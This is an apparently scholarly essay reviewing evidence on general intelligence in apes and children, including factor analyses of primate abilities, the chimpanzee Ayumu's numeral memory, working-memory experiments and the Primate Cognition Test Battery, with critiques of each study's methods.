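Herrmann and colleagues (2010) made the comparison that matters most to the argument about apes and humans, in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees*. They analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks about the physical and social world, a battery they had first used in 2007 to compare the two groups' averages. Neither group's scores fitted a single factor, and both groups had a similar factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one other factor, which covered some physical and some social tasks, while the children had separate factors for physical and social thinking. The children's abilities were thus less unified than the chimpanzees', which counts against the view that humans rose above apes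 by having more of one general ability. But the study tested only young children, and a battery that suits both toddlers and chimpanzees leaves out most of what adults do in intelligence tests.

### Why abilities might correlate

Where a positive manifold exists, it may have a cause other than intelligence. Almost every animal test requires the subject to approach strange equipment, see it clearly, handle it and want the food. A bold, hungry, sharp-eyed animal could beat a timid one on all the tests without reasoning any better. Bohn and colleagues found that lasting differences between apes accounted for more than three-quarters of the reliable variation in their scores, so passing moods were not the main cause. But lasting differences in timidity would produce the same result as lasting differences in intelligence.

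Burkart and colleagues define general intelligence by reasoning and flexible behaviour, and accept that a statistical factor alone is not enough to establish it. They judge that studies of rodents increasingly provide the further evidence needed, but that researchers have barely looked for it in primates and birds. They also argue that specialised skills are weaker evidence against general intelligence than they may seem, because a fixed solution that an adult animal inherited may look the same as one it learned by general means and practised until it became automatic.

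Burkart and colleagues also discuss mutualism, a theory that van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. On this theory, abilities start out independent but strengthen one another as they develop, so they become correlated without a common cause. Suppose that four young animals score (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3) on attention and memory. The correlation is 0. Now let each ability grow by half the starting level of the other, since an attentive animal has more to remember and an animal with a good memory knows better where to look. The scores become (1.5, 1.5), (2.5, 3.5), (3.5, 2.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the correlation is 0.8. A psychologist who tested only the adults would find a strong g, though it would reflect only the two abilities and their effects on each other's growth.

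A common cause behind g, such as the speed of nerve signals, might serve as the single quantity in Bostrom's growth equation, but if mutualism is right, g is only a result of growth.

Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) raise a more general objection in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, a commentary on the review. They call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and deny that a pattern in test scores shows how a mind works or how it evolved. In a used car, for example, the brakes, clutch and headlights are separate parts, but an inspector who tested a hundred cars of one model would find that those with good brakes tended to have good clutches and headlights, because some cars are newer and some owners more careful. This general factor would help a buyer choose among the hundred cars, but it would not correspond to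 any part of the car or show whether a van is better than a sports car.

Banerjee and colleagues, who believe their tamarins have a g, make nearly the same distinction for the opposite purpose. They argue that a mind could consist of specialised parts and still show a general factor, because some basic property of nervous tissue might make all the parts work better in one animal than in another. So g is compatible with the view that minds are collections of specialised abilities.

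### Comparing the averages of species

The case for G rests mainly on studies of primates. In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) combined published experiments on 24 genera, which are groups of closely related species. The experiments used 30 versions of nine kinds of problem. In one from 1932, two chimpanzees and two macaques walked through a series of rooms, saw food put into one of two containers in each room, and later returned to choose between the containers. The chimpanzees chose correctly 90 per cent of the time with ten rooms, and the macaques 80 per cent of the time with five.

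Deaner and colleagues modelled the performance of each genus in each experiment as

Z = θ + η + ε,

where θ is the general ability of the genus, η is any special strength or weakness it has on that kind of problem, and ε is error. None of the estimates of η differed reliably from zero. With θ alone, the model gave the right order for 194 of 229 pairs of genera, or 84.7 per cent, and adding η did not improve on this. The great apes came out significantly ahead of every other group. Later writers, including Amici and colleagues, report the 85 per cent as a share of variance, but it is a share of correctly ordered pairs. The same measure for individual tamarins was 64.5 per cent.

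The study is the best evidence for a general ranking among primates, although Deaner and colleagues call the idea of ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence "flawed". They defend the weaker claim that some groups have abilities that help across many kinds of problem. Their method also makes a consistent ranking more likely. When one genus did better on one type of problem and another did better on a different type within the same experiment, they generally recorded a tie if the results couldn't be sensibly averaged. The analysis therefore left out some of the reversals that would count against a general factor.

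In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food in the scientific literature for 62 species. One factor explained over 65 per cent of the variance, and species' scores on it agreed with the ranking by Deaner and colleagues. Such counts avoid the unfairness of giving the same apparatus to animals with different hands and habits. But the more closely people study a species, the more reports of every kind there will be. That alone would make the counts rise together, so the result depends on correcting properly for research effort. Amici and colleagues add that separate abilities could have evolved in parallel under the same pressures. Life in large groups, for example, might favour several of them at once.

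Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, extended the work to 69 species. They found that species differ most on the abilities that load most heavily on G, and that these abilities have also evolved fastest. This fits the idea that natural selection acted on something general. However, they compared only five abilities and took the data on four from Reader and colleagues, so the study is not an independent confirmation.

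None of these three datasets included humans. Humans would be hard to add to the counts because primatologists don't publish reports of human tool use. Ranking humans highest on G therefore means extrapolating from other primates, on the assumption that whatever separates apes from monkeys also separates humans from apes. The datasets also provide no evidence on whether G extends to crows or bees.

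Amici and colleagues found that species ranked less consistently, even among primates. They reanalysed the scores of 99 individuals from seven species, again without humans, on 17 tasks in four domains: holding back an impulse, remembering where food was, following food under cups that changed places, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food within reach. General differences between species explained 17 per cent of the variance. Differences between species that depended on the domain explained another 17 per cent, and the remaining 66 per cent was error. Spider monkeys did best with cloths and strings, orangutans were best at holding back, and chimpanzees and bonobos were strong on memory and on moving cups. The great apes did not outperform the three monkey species overall. In these data g was also weaker than G, since consistent differences between individuals of the same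 species explained less than 4 per cent of the variance.

Valen Johnson, a statistician, co-wrote both this study and Deaner's, and the two used similar models, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Different experimenters tested different species in the later study, which could have created false differences between domains. But when Amici and colleagues looked only at the three monkey species, which one person had tested, domains still mattered about as much. They suspect that the choice of tasks explains more of the disagreement. Deaner's collection included tool use, at which great apes excel, and almost no tests of impulse control. Many of its tasks were also complicated enough to need several abilities. If apes are especially good at a few things, a complicated task is more likely to require at least one of them, and apes will then seem better at everything.

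## Tests on which chimpanzees have been said to beat people

The studies that ranked primates on G left humans out, so placing humans at the top requires experiments in which people and apes do the same task. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007), which describes the most famous of these, reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu remembered briefly displayed numerals better than university students did. The claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than people has since spread widely. But other researchers have shown that trained people can match Ayumu on the main test, and some doubt that the test measures working memory at all.

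### Ayumu and the numerals

Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa worked with six chimpanzees at Kyoto University, three mothers and their young. One mother, Ai, had an advantage because she had already learned to label sets of objects with numerals, the first chimpanzee to do so. In 2004, when the young chimpanzees were four, the researchers began teaching the animals to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a touch screen, with the numerals in new positions on every trial. About a year later, they added a masking task. As soon as the animal touched the lowest numeral, white squares replaced the others, and the animal had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. The young chimpanzees generally did better than their mothers, and Ai's son, Ayumu, did best.

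In the masking task, a chimpanzee can study the screen for as long as it likes before the first touch. Inoue and Matsuzawa limited the viewing time in a "limited-hold" task. Five numerals appeared, for example 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and white squares replaced them after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest display leaves no time to look around the screen. Guessing would produce the right order about once in 120 trials.

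Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu and Ai with nine university students. When the numerals were displayed for 210 milliseconds, Ayumu was right on about 79 per cent of trials, and every student scored far lower. The students' accuracy fell as the display time got shorter, while Ayumu's hardly changed. At 650 milliseconds Ayumu and the students did not differ significantly. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans. They likened this memory to eidetic imagery, the ability to retain a detailed image of a complex scene, which some children have and tend to lose as they grow up.

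But Ai, the only other chimpanzee in the comparison, scored below the students' average and, like them, did worse with shorter displays. The evidence that chimpanzees beat people on this task therefore came from one animal.

### Practice

Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student did one. The difference in practice was even larger than that, because Ayumu had already spent a long time on the numerals and the masking task. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) gives an idea of how much these animals practise. For that later study, Ai and Ayumu came to the test booth on 630 days in under four years, usually for four to six sessions of 50 trials, or more than 100,000 trials each.

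Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice on the limited-hold task, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. In 2010, the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two university students, who surpassed Ayumu and were right on 90 per cent of trials. Cook and Wilson also wrote to the journal *Science* to complain that people kept repeating the original claim despite a "basic methodological error", as Collins (2024) recounts in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, a blog post correcting an earlier one that had accepted the claim.

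The results from four trained people show that people can reach Ayumu's score on this task, but four is too few to show that the average person would beat the average chimpanzee after equal practice. Practice alone does not explain Ayumu's score, because Ai had worked with numerals for far longer and still did worse. Ayumu must have had some further advantage, perhaps youth or an unusual talent.

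Matsuzawa responds to the training studies in *Primate Memory* (2021), reporting that people at the Kyoto laboratory also improved with practice, but that none has ever matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on the masking task with all nine numerals. People can usually do that task if they first study the screen for ten to twenty seconds. Ayumu, at five and a half, looked for an average of 670 milliseconds and got more than 80 per cent of trials right, according to *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014). Matsuzawa, who co-wrote that paper, concedes in it that trained people can do about as well as Ayumu on the easier test with five numerals.

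The nine-numeral record may well stand, but it is hard to interpret. Matsuzawa's essay does not report how many people trained or for how long, and an adult who starts at twenty may not be a fair match for an animal that started at four. A proper comparison would need children with as much practice as Ayumu had, and other young chimpanzees with the same training. The essay also states that all three young chimpanzees did much better than people on the limited-hold task, but the 2007 paper gives results on that task only for Ayumu and Ai. If Ayumu is exceptional, his scores could give a misleading idea of chimpanzee memory, just as testing only a memory champion would give a misleading idea of human memory.

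### Is it working memory?

In *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (2022), Read, Manrique and Walker reviewed the experiments and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Inoue and Matsuzawa's. They estimated that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, plus or minus one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, plus or minus two, for adult humans.

Read and colleagues argue that the masking task requires less memory than it seems to. The animal can still see the first numeral when it touches it, and only one square is left at the end, so with five numerals it has to remember the positions of only three. With nine numerals, however, the same subtraction leaves seven positions, and by this count Ayumu would equal the traditional human figure. Read and colleagues avoid that result by denying that Ayumu was using working memory and suggesting a camera-like image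 instead. In support, they report that Ayumu lost the ability when the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, but Inoue and Matsuzawa's data show no such loss.

Some critics suspect that Ayumu was relying on an afterimage, because plain white squares may not erase the trace that a bright display leaves in the eye. Matsuzawa describes an incident that counts against this. During a limited-hold trial, a noise outside distracted Ayumu, and the numerals had vanished by the time he looked back at the screen about ten seconds later. He still touched the squares in the right order. An afterimage should have faded by then, but this was a single unplanned trial.

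However Ayumu did the task, it does not test the updating part of working memory. The numerals stay in place after squares cover them, so the animal never has to revise what it remembers.

### Two items or four

In *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction*, Völter, Mundry and colleagues (2019) directly tested how well 13 zoo chimpanzees update their working memory. They hid food in closed boxes and let the animal open one at a time, with 15 seconds between choices. Reopening an empty box wasted a turn, so the animal had to keep updating its memory of which boxes it had tried. The test began with two boxes, and the researchers added another each time the animal completed several trials in a row without a mistake.

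When the boxes looked different and stayed in place, six chimpanzees reached the six-box stage, where they opened an average of 5.62 boxes before repeating one. Seven-year-old children had averaged 5.3 in an earlier experiment of the same kind.

We can estimate roughly how much memory such a score requires. An animal that chose among six boxes at random would open 2.8 on average before its first repeat. It would average 4.2 if it avoided the last two boxes it had opened and otherwise chose at random, and 5.5 if it avoided the last four. The six successful chimpanzees therefore seem to have remembered about four choices or more, which agrees with what Völter and colleagues report for their best animals. The researchers also wrote in The Conversation that one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

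Read and colleagues object that the comparison sets the best chimpanzees against average children. This problem was worse when the researchers shuffled the boxes after every choice, so that only the boxes' appearance could help. One chimpanzee, Kofi, reached six boxes in that version and averaged 5.67, against 4.0 for the seven-year-olds. Read and colleagues exclude Kofi as an outlier and place chimpanzees as a group level with children of about three and a half. They are right that a typical chimpanzee does not remember like a typical seven-year-old, but an average doesn't show the upper limit. If nearly half the animals could remember four choices, a range of one to three items is too low for the species.

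Read and colleagues base their estimate of how many things a chimpanzee can hold in mind on nut-cracking in the wild. At Bossou in Guinea, chimpanzees crack nuts with one loose stone as a hammer and another as an anvil, and about a quarter of them never learn how. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, they use exposed tree roots as anvils, and all of them learn. Read and colleagues infer that the Bossou animals that fail can hold only two things in mind, while the task requires three: the nut, the hammer and the anvil. They reason that two are enough at Taï because the root is always in view. But the two populations differ in many other ways, and a loose anvil may be harder to handle.

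They also cite an experiment in which orangutans and gorillas chose between two sticks to reach a grape. When the apes could see everything at once and both sticks were long enough, they chose at random. When they saw the grape and each stick one at a time, they preferred the longer stick even if the shorter one was long enough. Read and colleagues conclude that the apes remembered the lengths of the sticks but forgot the distance to the grape. An ape that remembered the distance only roughly would also have chosen the longer stick, to be safe.

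The human figure is uncertain too. People reach seven items partly by using tricks, such as repeating the items silently or grouping them. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that people can keep about four items in the focus of attention. The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks much larger when the human estimate includes these tricks.

Search strategies also complicate the experiment with the boxes. Someone who opens a fixed row of boxes from left to right needs to remember only the last one opened. Humans use such strategies and the chimpanzees did not, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*. A chimpanzee that scores as well as a child may therefore be remembering more than the child. Völter and colleagues suggest, in a passage quoted by Guernsey Press (2019), that strategies may be a better candidate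 for what separates the two species than "memory capacity per se".

### Remembering what came first

In the experiments with numerals and boxes, the numerals appeared all at once and the animals had learned their order in training, so they never had to remember the order in which they had seen things. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, tested memory for order in bonobos, including Kanzi, whom Bostrom compared with Edward Witten.

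The first test was of memory for a single colour. A blue or yellow square appeared for two seconds and vanished, and after a delay the bonobo had to pick the same colour from a pair. Kanzi and a younger male, Teco, needed about 1,700 trials just to learn to match a colour that stayed in view. The table gives the percentage of correct choices after each delay, where guessing would give 50%.

| Delay | Kanzi | Teco |
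|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 88 |
| 2 seconds | 71 | 72 |
| 5 seconds | 58 | 57 |
| 10 seconds | 55 | 53 |

After ten seconds neither score differed reliably from guessing, whereas people can remember such things for days.

In the test of order, the screen showed two colours in succession. The bonobo had to press the left button if A came before B, and the right button after any other sequence (B then A, or the same colour twice). Four bonobos had an average of 2,370 trials each and were still close to chance at the end. Five students, who were told only to collect happy faces and avoid sad ones, reached 79 per cent correct after about 22 trials.

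Kanzi's score of 61 to 63 per cent on each kind of sequence over the whole test does not show that the bonobo learned anything. After every mistake the computer repeated the sequence until Kanzi got it right, and the repeats counted towards the score. An animal that guessed on each new sequence and switched buttons after a mistake would score 67 per cent without remembering any colours.

Lind and colleagues conclude that bonobos, like the other mammals and birds tested, lack a faithful memory for sequences. The gap between 22 trials and more than 2,000 is the largest in any of these experiments, and it favours humans. But memory may not explain all of it. A bonobo could remember that yellow came before blue and still not discover that the order determined which button to press. The students could put the sequences into words and try out rules, and they had taken many similar tests before.

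Bonobos forgot a colour in ten seconds, while chimpanzees remembered several boxes at intervals of 15 seconds, probably partly because the same two colours came up hundreds of times and the bonobos could easily confuse one trial with the last. In a second experiment, Völter and colleagues found that their chimpanzees did worse specifically when they had competing information to remember. Boxes with food in them also resemble what a chimpanzee has to remember in a forest, unlike a blue square that stands for nothing. Any single figure for the memory of apes, whether two items or seven, therefore depends heavily on what the ape has to remember and what else it has seen.

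### The matching game

Chimpanzees also seemed to beat people in a competitive game that Martin and colleagues reported in 2014. Two players sit at separate screens, and each presses a left or right button without knowing what the other will do. One player, the matcher, wins if both choose the same side, and the other, the mismatcher, wins if they choose different sides. In one version the payoffs are as follows, in pieces of apple for chimpanzees or coins for people.

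| | Mismatcher chooses left | Mismatcher chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher chooses left** | Matcher 4, mismatcher 0 | Matcher 0, mismatcher 2 |
| **Matcher chooses right** | Matcher 0, mismatcher 2 | Matcher 1, mismatcher 0 |

A predictable player will lose to an alert opponent, so both players should vary their choices. Game theory shows how often each should choose each side. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. If the mismatcher goes right in a share q of the rounds, the matcher earns an average of 4 × (1 − q) by going left and 1 × q by going right. These are equal when q is 0.8. If the mismatcher went right less often, the matcher could do better by always going left. The mismatcher wins 2 on either side, so by the same reasoning the matcher should go right half the time.

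The prediction is surprising because the matcher's payoffs determine what the mismatcher should do. Martin and colleagues tested it by having six chimpanzees, in mother-and-child pairs, play three games with different payoffs for the matcher. The mismatchers should have gone right in 50, 75 and 80 per cent of rounds, and they did so in 50, 73 and 79 per cent. People played only the third game. The chimpanzees' choices differed from the equilibrium by an average of 0.02, and people's by 0.135. Players who tossed coins would differ from it by 0.15.

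Practice is again an obvious objection, because the chimpanzees played far more rounds than the human students and had years of experience with touch screens. But the chimpanzees were also closer to the equilibrium in their first 400 rounds, which is how many the students played. Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, says in its account of the study that the students had used touch screens and played video games before.

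Low motivation is a better objection to the results from the 16 Japanese students, who played for one-yen coins. Martin and colleagues therefore ran the game with 12 men in Bossou, who placed bottle caps face up or face down instead of pressing buttons. The men earned an average of 10,000 Guinean francs, which the researchers estimate was worth about as much to them as $134 would be to an American. They strayed from the equilibrium about as far as the students did, so low stakes do not explain the students' results. The chimpanzees knew their opponents well because mothers played with their children, but the men in Bossou also knew one another and could see each other as they played.

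The result is fairly reliable as a description of how the players chose, but it does not show that the chimpanzees played better, because a player can be closer to the equilibrium without earning more. At the equilibrium, the matcher earns 0.8 per round on average and the mismatcher earns 1, for a total of 1.8. If both choose by tossing a coin, the mismatcher still earns 1 but the matcher earns 1.25, which raises their total by a quarter. *Game Theory Chimps* (2014), a blog post on the study, makes a similar point, that players can earn more between them by straying from the equilibrium. An individual may also do better by leaving it. If the matcher goes left 60 per cent of the time, for example, the mismatcher does best by always going right. No chimpanzee played against a human, so the experiment does not show which would have won.

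The researchers have some evidence that the chimpanzees paid closer attention to their opponents. When they fitted a statistical model of learning, the chimpanzees appeared to adjust more strongly to the other player's recent choices, although this analysis left out a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions, in which an animal had stuck almost entirely to one side. Colin Camerer, the economist who led the study, suggested to the Los Angeles Times (2014) that "the humans are overthinking it". *Game Theory Metrics of Human Choice Behavior*, a thesis written in response, likewise attributes people's choices to high cognitive ability rather than low. Even if that is true, the chimpanzees still have the advantage at this task, and if people do worse at it because they are cleverer, then their abilities do not all rise together.

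### What one victory would prove

The evidence does not support the general claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. Trained people match or beat the chimpanzee Ayumu with five numerals, and chimpanzees and bonobos show no sign of outdoing human adults on tests that require updating or memory for order. The results that still favor chimpanzees are Ayumu's record with nine numerals and chimpanzees' play in one simple game, which is closer than people's to what game theory predicts.

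If Ayumu's record holds up and no human can match it after any amount of practice, it would matter more than the chimpanzees' wins over two-year-olds on a few tasks in the 2007 battery, because he would have beaten adults. Humans would then not be superior to Ayumu in every respect. To show the same for chimpanzees as a species, researchers would have to find his advantage in the average chimpanzee, and Ai's scores give little reason to expect it.

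Even if chimpanzees as a species were better at taking in a scene at a glance, humans could still outrank them on a looser kind of single scale. Humans could have much more general ability while chimpanzees had a special gift for this, and Deaner and colleagues' model of primate abilities allows for such exceptions. A defender of the scale would have to argue that the gift counts for little against everything that humans do better, and most people would probably agree.

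Matsuzawa's explanation of Ayumu's memory would count more strongly against the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. He proposes that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had this kind of memory, and that humans lost it in exchange for language. If so, the change that gave humans their most powerful ability also weakened this kind of memory, and human evolution was partly a trade between abilities rather than a rise in all of them.

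There is little evidence so far that humans traded this kind of memory for language. If the ancestor had such a memory, we might expect to find it in gorillas, orangutans and more chimpanzees than Ayumu. The trained students' results also fit the theory poorly, since they kept their language and still learned to remember five numerals shown for a fifth of a second.

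## Physical and social thinking in apes and young children

The experiments with Ayumu and the other trained chimpanzees involved only a few animals and a few kinds of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared 243 apes and children on 16 tasks. They considered two competing answers to the question of what humans gained when their brains grew to roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains.

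The general intelligence hypothesis holds that a larger brain improves every kind of thinking, including memory, learning speed and planning. If this is right, humans should outperform apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans evolved special skills for communicating with other people and learning from them. Children develop these skills early and use them to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge, so a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. If this hypothesis is right, then at some age before schooling has had much effect, children should be about as good as apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with other minds.

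### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

The researchers assembled the Primate Cognition Test Battery, mostly from earlier experiments on primates. Ten of its tasks concern the physical world and cover space, quantities and causality. The other six concern the social world and cover social learning, communication and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others see, want or know. In most tasks an experimenter sat at a table behind a clear window or a mesh panel, and the subject chose a cup by putting a finger through a hole.

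The subjects were 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children within two months of age two and a half. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the orangutans six. None had encountered the tasks before, and each spent three to five hours on them over several days.

On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were right about 68 per cent of the time and orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, children scored about 74 per cent, chimpanzees 36 and orangutans 33. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural hypothesis and no support for the general one. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on each task.

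| Task | What the subject has to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember which two of three cups hide rewards | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Find a reward that moved out of sight inside a small cup | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Keep track of a cup while its tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Keep track of a cup while it changes places with others | 57 | 70 | 47 |
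| Relative numbers | Choose the larger of two amounts | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition | Choose the larger amount after one has been added to | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Use a rattle to tell which cup is full | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Choose the cloth or board with a bump under it | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Pull in a distant reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choose the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
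| Social learning | Copy the experimenter's way of solving a problem | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Use a look, a point or a marker to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing | Show someone which cup holds the reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Gesture where the other person can see it | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where the experimenter is looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Choose the cup the experimenter tried and failed to reach | 85 | 59 | 56 |

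Children did reliably better than chimpanzees on nine tasks: object permanence, three of the four causal tasks, and every social task except pointing. Chimpanzees did reliably better on three: following cups that changed places, adding quantities, and using a stick to get a reward, which they were about three times as likely to do. Neither group did reliably better on the other four.

### How far the averages depend on two tasks

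The tie on the physical tasks depends on the tool-use task, which had only one trial. Chimpanzees did so much better on it that it cancelled out the children's lead on the other three causal tasks. Without tool use, the same averaging method gives children about 73 per cent and chimpanzees about 67.

The social average depends even more on one task. Herrmann and colleagues averaged the tasks within each area and then averaged the areas, so social learning, with one task and three trials, counted for a third of the social score. That task accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in social scores between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children still score higher, at 68 per cent to the chimpanzees' 49.

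It is also doubtful that this task measured an ability. Subjects scored by using the experimenter's method, so an ape that reached the reward another way got no credit. Herrmann and colleagues later explained that apes "often prefer to solve it in their own way". A strong inclination to copy may well be what allows children to absorb a culture, but it is different from being better at solving problems.

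Guessing made the differences on physical tasks look smaller than they were. Subjects could score by luck on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones. In the noise task, for example, a subject that guessed between two cups would be right half the time. If subjects guessed whenever they did not know, the chimpanzees, who scored 61 per cent, knew the answer on 22 per cent of trials, and the children, who scored 85 per cent, knew it on 70 per cent. The gap in knowledge would then be 48 points, twice the 24-point gap in scores.

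Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children's success with the rattling cup and the bump under the cloth could also mean that humans are especially good at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. The researchers think it plausible that this understanding evolved first for dealing with people and later spread to objects, but the test battery cannot show which came first.

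### Human testers and human habits

Almost five months after the study appeared, *Science* printed a critical letter from four primatologists and a reply. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten (2008) objected that the children had several advantages. They sat on or beside a parent, who might give unintended cues, as the questioners of the horse Clever Hans did. They also heard spoken instructions, were used to strangers, and were tested by a member of their own species. The apes were alone, confined, and tested by a human. These differences may matter little in tasks that involve a stick or a cup, but a social task depends on the relation between subject and tester. The primatologists added that chimpanzees readily learn techniques from chimpanzees they know and pass them on accurately.

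In their reply, Herrmann and colleagues argued that most of these advantages would have helped children on both physical and social tasks, and that only the tester's species could explain why the children led only on the social ones. Where possible, they had chosen social tasks on which apes in earlier experiments did about as well with a human as with another ape. They had also measured how willingly each subject approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness did not predict social scores in any of the three species. Only one existing study of social learning had directly compared human and ape demonstrators, and its apes did equally well with both.

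The reply also cited a survey by Boesch (2007), one of the letter's signers. *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* reviewed 23 published comparisons of humans and chimpanzees and found no reliable connection between using a human tester and concluding that humans were superior. But nearly all the studies used human testers, so there was little to compare them with. The results did vary with other testing conditions. Humans came out ahead in all ten studies in which only the chimpanzees were behind a barrier and only the children had a parent with them, but in none of the five that avoided both differences.

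Boesch's figures weaken the argument that differences such as barriers and the presence of parents affect physical and social tasks alike. Mesh, for example, might interfere more with reading a pointing finger than with watching a cup. But the figures do not prove that these differences produced the results, since the studies may also have used different tasks. In the 2007 study, the children also sat behind a window for most tasks, and the experimenters told parents not to help. Tomasello and Call (2008), both members of the 2007 team, replied to Boesch that researchers had controlled for most such differences. They added that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from apes raised by people, that they have more.

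Experience may explain part of the children's lead, though, if apes raised by people do better. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, observe that children grow up among people who point, show things and hand them over every day, while most captive apes do not. In an older experiment, children beat apes on average at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. But two of the apes, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, had grown up in human surroundings and did about as well as the children. Two animals are too few to show how most apes would turn out, but their results do show that a low average among sanctuary apes is poor evidence of what the species could learn.

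Human carers fed and looked after the sanctuary apes as they grew up, but contact with a carer is not the same as a childhood in a family, and its quality varies. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports that even two groups of chimpanzees raised by people in nurseries differed significantly in joint attention and cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues could accept that experience matters, because their hypothesis gives it a large role in children. They disagree with Leavens and colleagues about whether apes with a child's experience would acquire a child's social skills.

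Later work with other animals raises a further doubt about the social tasks. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the whole battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. Chimpanzees beat the macaques on spatial understanding and tool use but on none of the social tasks. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that four species of parrot also performed much like chimpanzees on the social tasks, although the parrots often did no better than guessing across the battery.

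Apes, monkeys and parrots may be alike in their social thinking, or the tasks may be too closely built around human habits to detect differences among other animals. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the battery may underestimate both the animals' abilities and the differences between species. Results from dogs fit the explanation that the tasks are built around human habits. Herrmann and colleagues report that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and suggest this is connected to dogs having been bred to live among people. Dogs also show that an animal can do well on social tasks without language, so the year or so that the children had been talking need not explain all of their lead, though it could explain some of it.

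### Children and apes of the same age

Leavens and colleagues also criticize the study for comparing two-year-old children with apes aged 3 to 21. The children's younger age seems to make their performance more impressive. But the study cannot show how human and ape minds develop, because the children were at the start of their development and many of the apes were near or past the end of theirs.

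Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared 48 children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged about two, three or four. They used nine social and five physical tasks, many of them from the 2007 battery. Three more tasks measured attention and motivation, and the two groups did not differ on these. At two, children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but children were already ahead on social ones. The children then improved quickly on both kinds, while the apes hardly changed. By three the children led on physical tasks as well, and by four the lead was large.

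Wobber and colleagues followed 44 young chimpanzees and bonobos for three years, the oldest until they were about eight, and found no spurt in learning after weaning. Such a spurt seemed possible because these apes normally stop nursing at about four and must then find all their own food, and it might have let them catch up with children. More than half of the two-year-old children could tell which container an experimenter was trying to reach, but the apes did not meet that standard until seven. Even at eight, the apes did not meet it for copying an action or for completing one that the experimenter had tried and failed to finish.

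The apes' advantage with sticks also did not appear when apes and children were compared at the same age. Most of the four-year-old children used the stick successfully, while most apes did not until they were seven. Apes did not reach the researchers' standard at a younger age than children on any of the 14 tasks. The chimpanzees thus did better at tool use in 2007 because practised older apes were compared with toddlers who were a year or two too young to manage it.

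Children's scores on the physical tasks match chimpanzees' only for a short time. This undermines a suggestion Herrmann and colleagues made in 2007, that a two-year-old's understanding of the physical world is still basically that of the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Children start life unable to do any of these tasks and later overtake apes, so their average has to pass the chimpanzees' at some age, whatever the ancestor was like. The more informative result is that the children overtook the apes on social tasks first.

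Most of the apes in the 2014 comparison were orphans, which might have held them back. Wobber and colleagues checked this by comparing 13 orphans with 13 apes raised by their mothers. The orphans did worse on the physical tasks but not on the social ones, so losing a mother does not seem to explain the social gap, though it may have made the apes look weaker with objects than they are. The comparison does not address the objection about human upbringing, because an ape mother does not teach her young how people point.

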